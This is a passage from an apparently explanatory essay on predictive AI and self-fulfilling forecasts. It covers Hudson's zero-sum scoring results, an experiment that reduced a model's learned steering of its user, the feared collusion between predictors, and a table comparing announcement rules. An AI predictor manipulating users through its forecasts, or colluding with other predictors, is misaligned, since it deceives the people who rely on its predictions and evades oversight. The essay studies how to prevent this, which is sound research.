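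Hudson proves that the person takes their preferred action in every equilibrium, that is, whenever no predictor can do better by changing only its own forecasts. Among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum ones achieve this, so Hudson concludes that the incentive is very unlikely to arise by accident. In a toy experiment, Hudson took a model that had learned to steer its user and trained two slightly different versions of its predictions against each other. This reduced the steering faster and further than just removing the reward for it.

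The proofs assume that all the predictors have the same information. The actions must also be specific enough, because if someone asks only which restaurant to visit, a forecast can still influence what they order there. Zero-sum scores remove one motive for the collusion that Armstrong and O'Rourke feared, since the predictors can't both raise their scores, but they don't help if both want something other than a high score.

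Heitzig's formula for how people respond to each forecast of the startup's success makes it possible to compare these approaches. The table assumes that readers act on the midpoint of an announced range.

| How the announcement is chosen | Announcement | Actual chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the effect of announcing it | 40% | 31% |
| Pick the fixed point with the lowest risk of failure | 90% | 90% |
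| Smallest self-consistent interval | 10% to 40% | 18% |
| Interval that includes every fixed point | 10% to 90% | 42% |
| Let the founder choose after seeing honest forecasts for every possible announcement | 100% | 95% |

In the last row, joint scoring makes the predictors honest with the founder, but the founder then has a reason to mislead the investors. The consistency condition would rule out that misleading announcement. Heitzig's smallest interval is accurate and leaves the oracle no choice, but it gives the startup the worst chance of all because the rule ignores which outcome people want.

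Taking the choice away from the oracle therefore gives it to whoever picks the rule. This is still an improvement, because people can inspect a rule before anyone uses it. For a question as serious as a bank run, a rule that considers harm seems better than one that ignores it. But the scaffold would have to rely on the Predictor's estimates of harm, and an error in those could lead it to publish the forecast that causes the runs.
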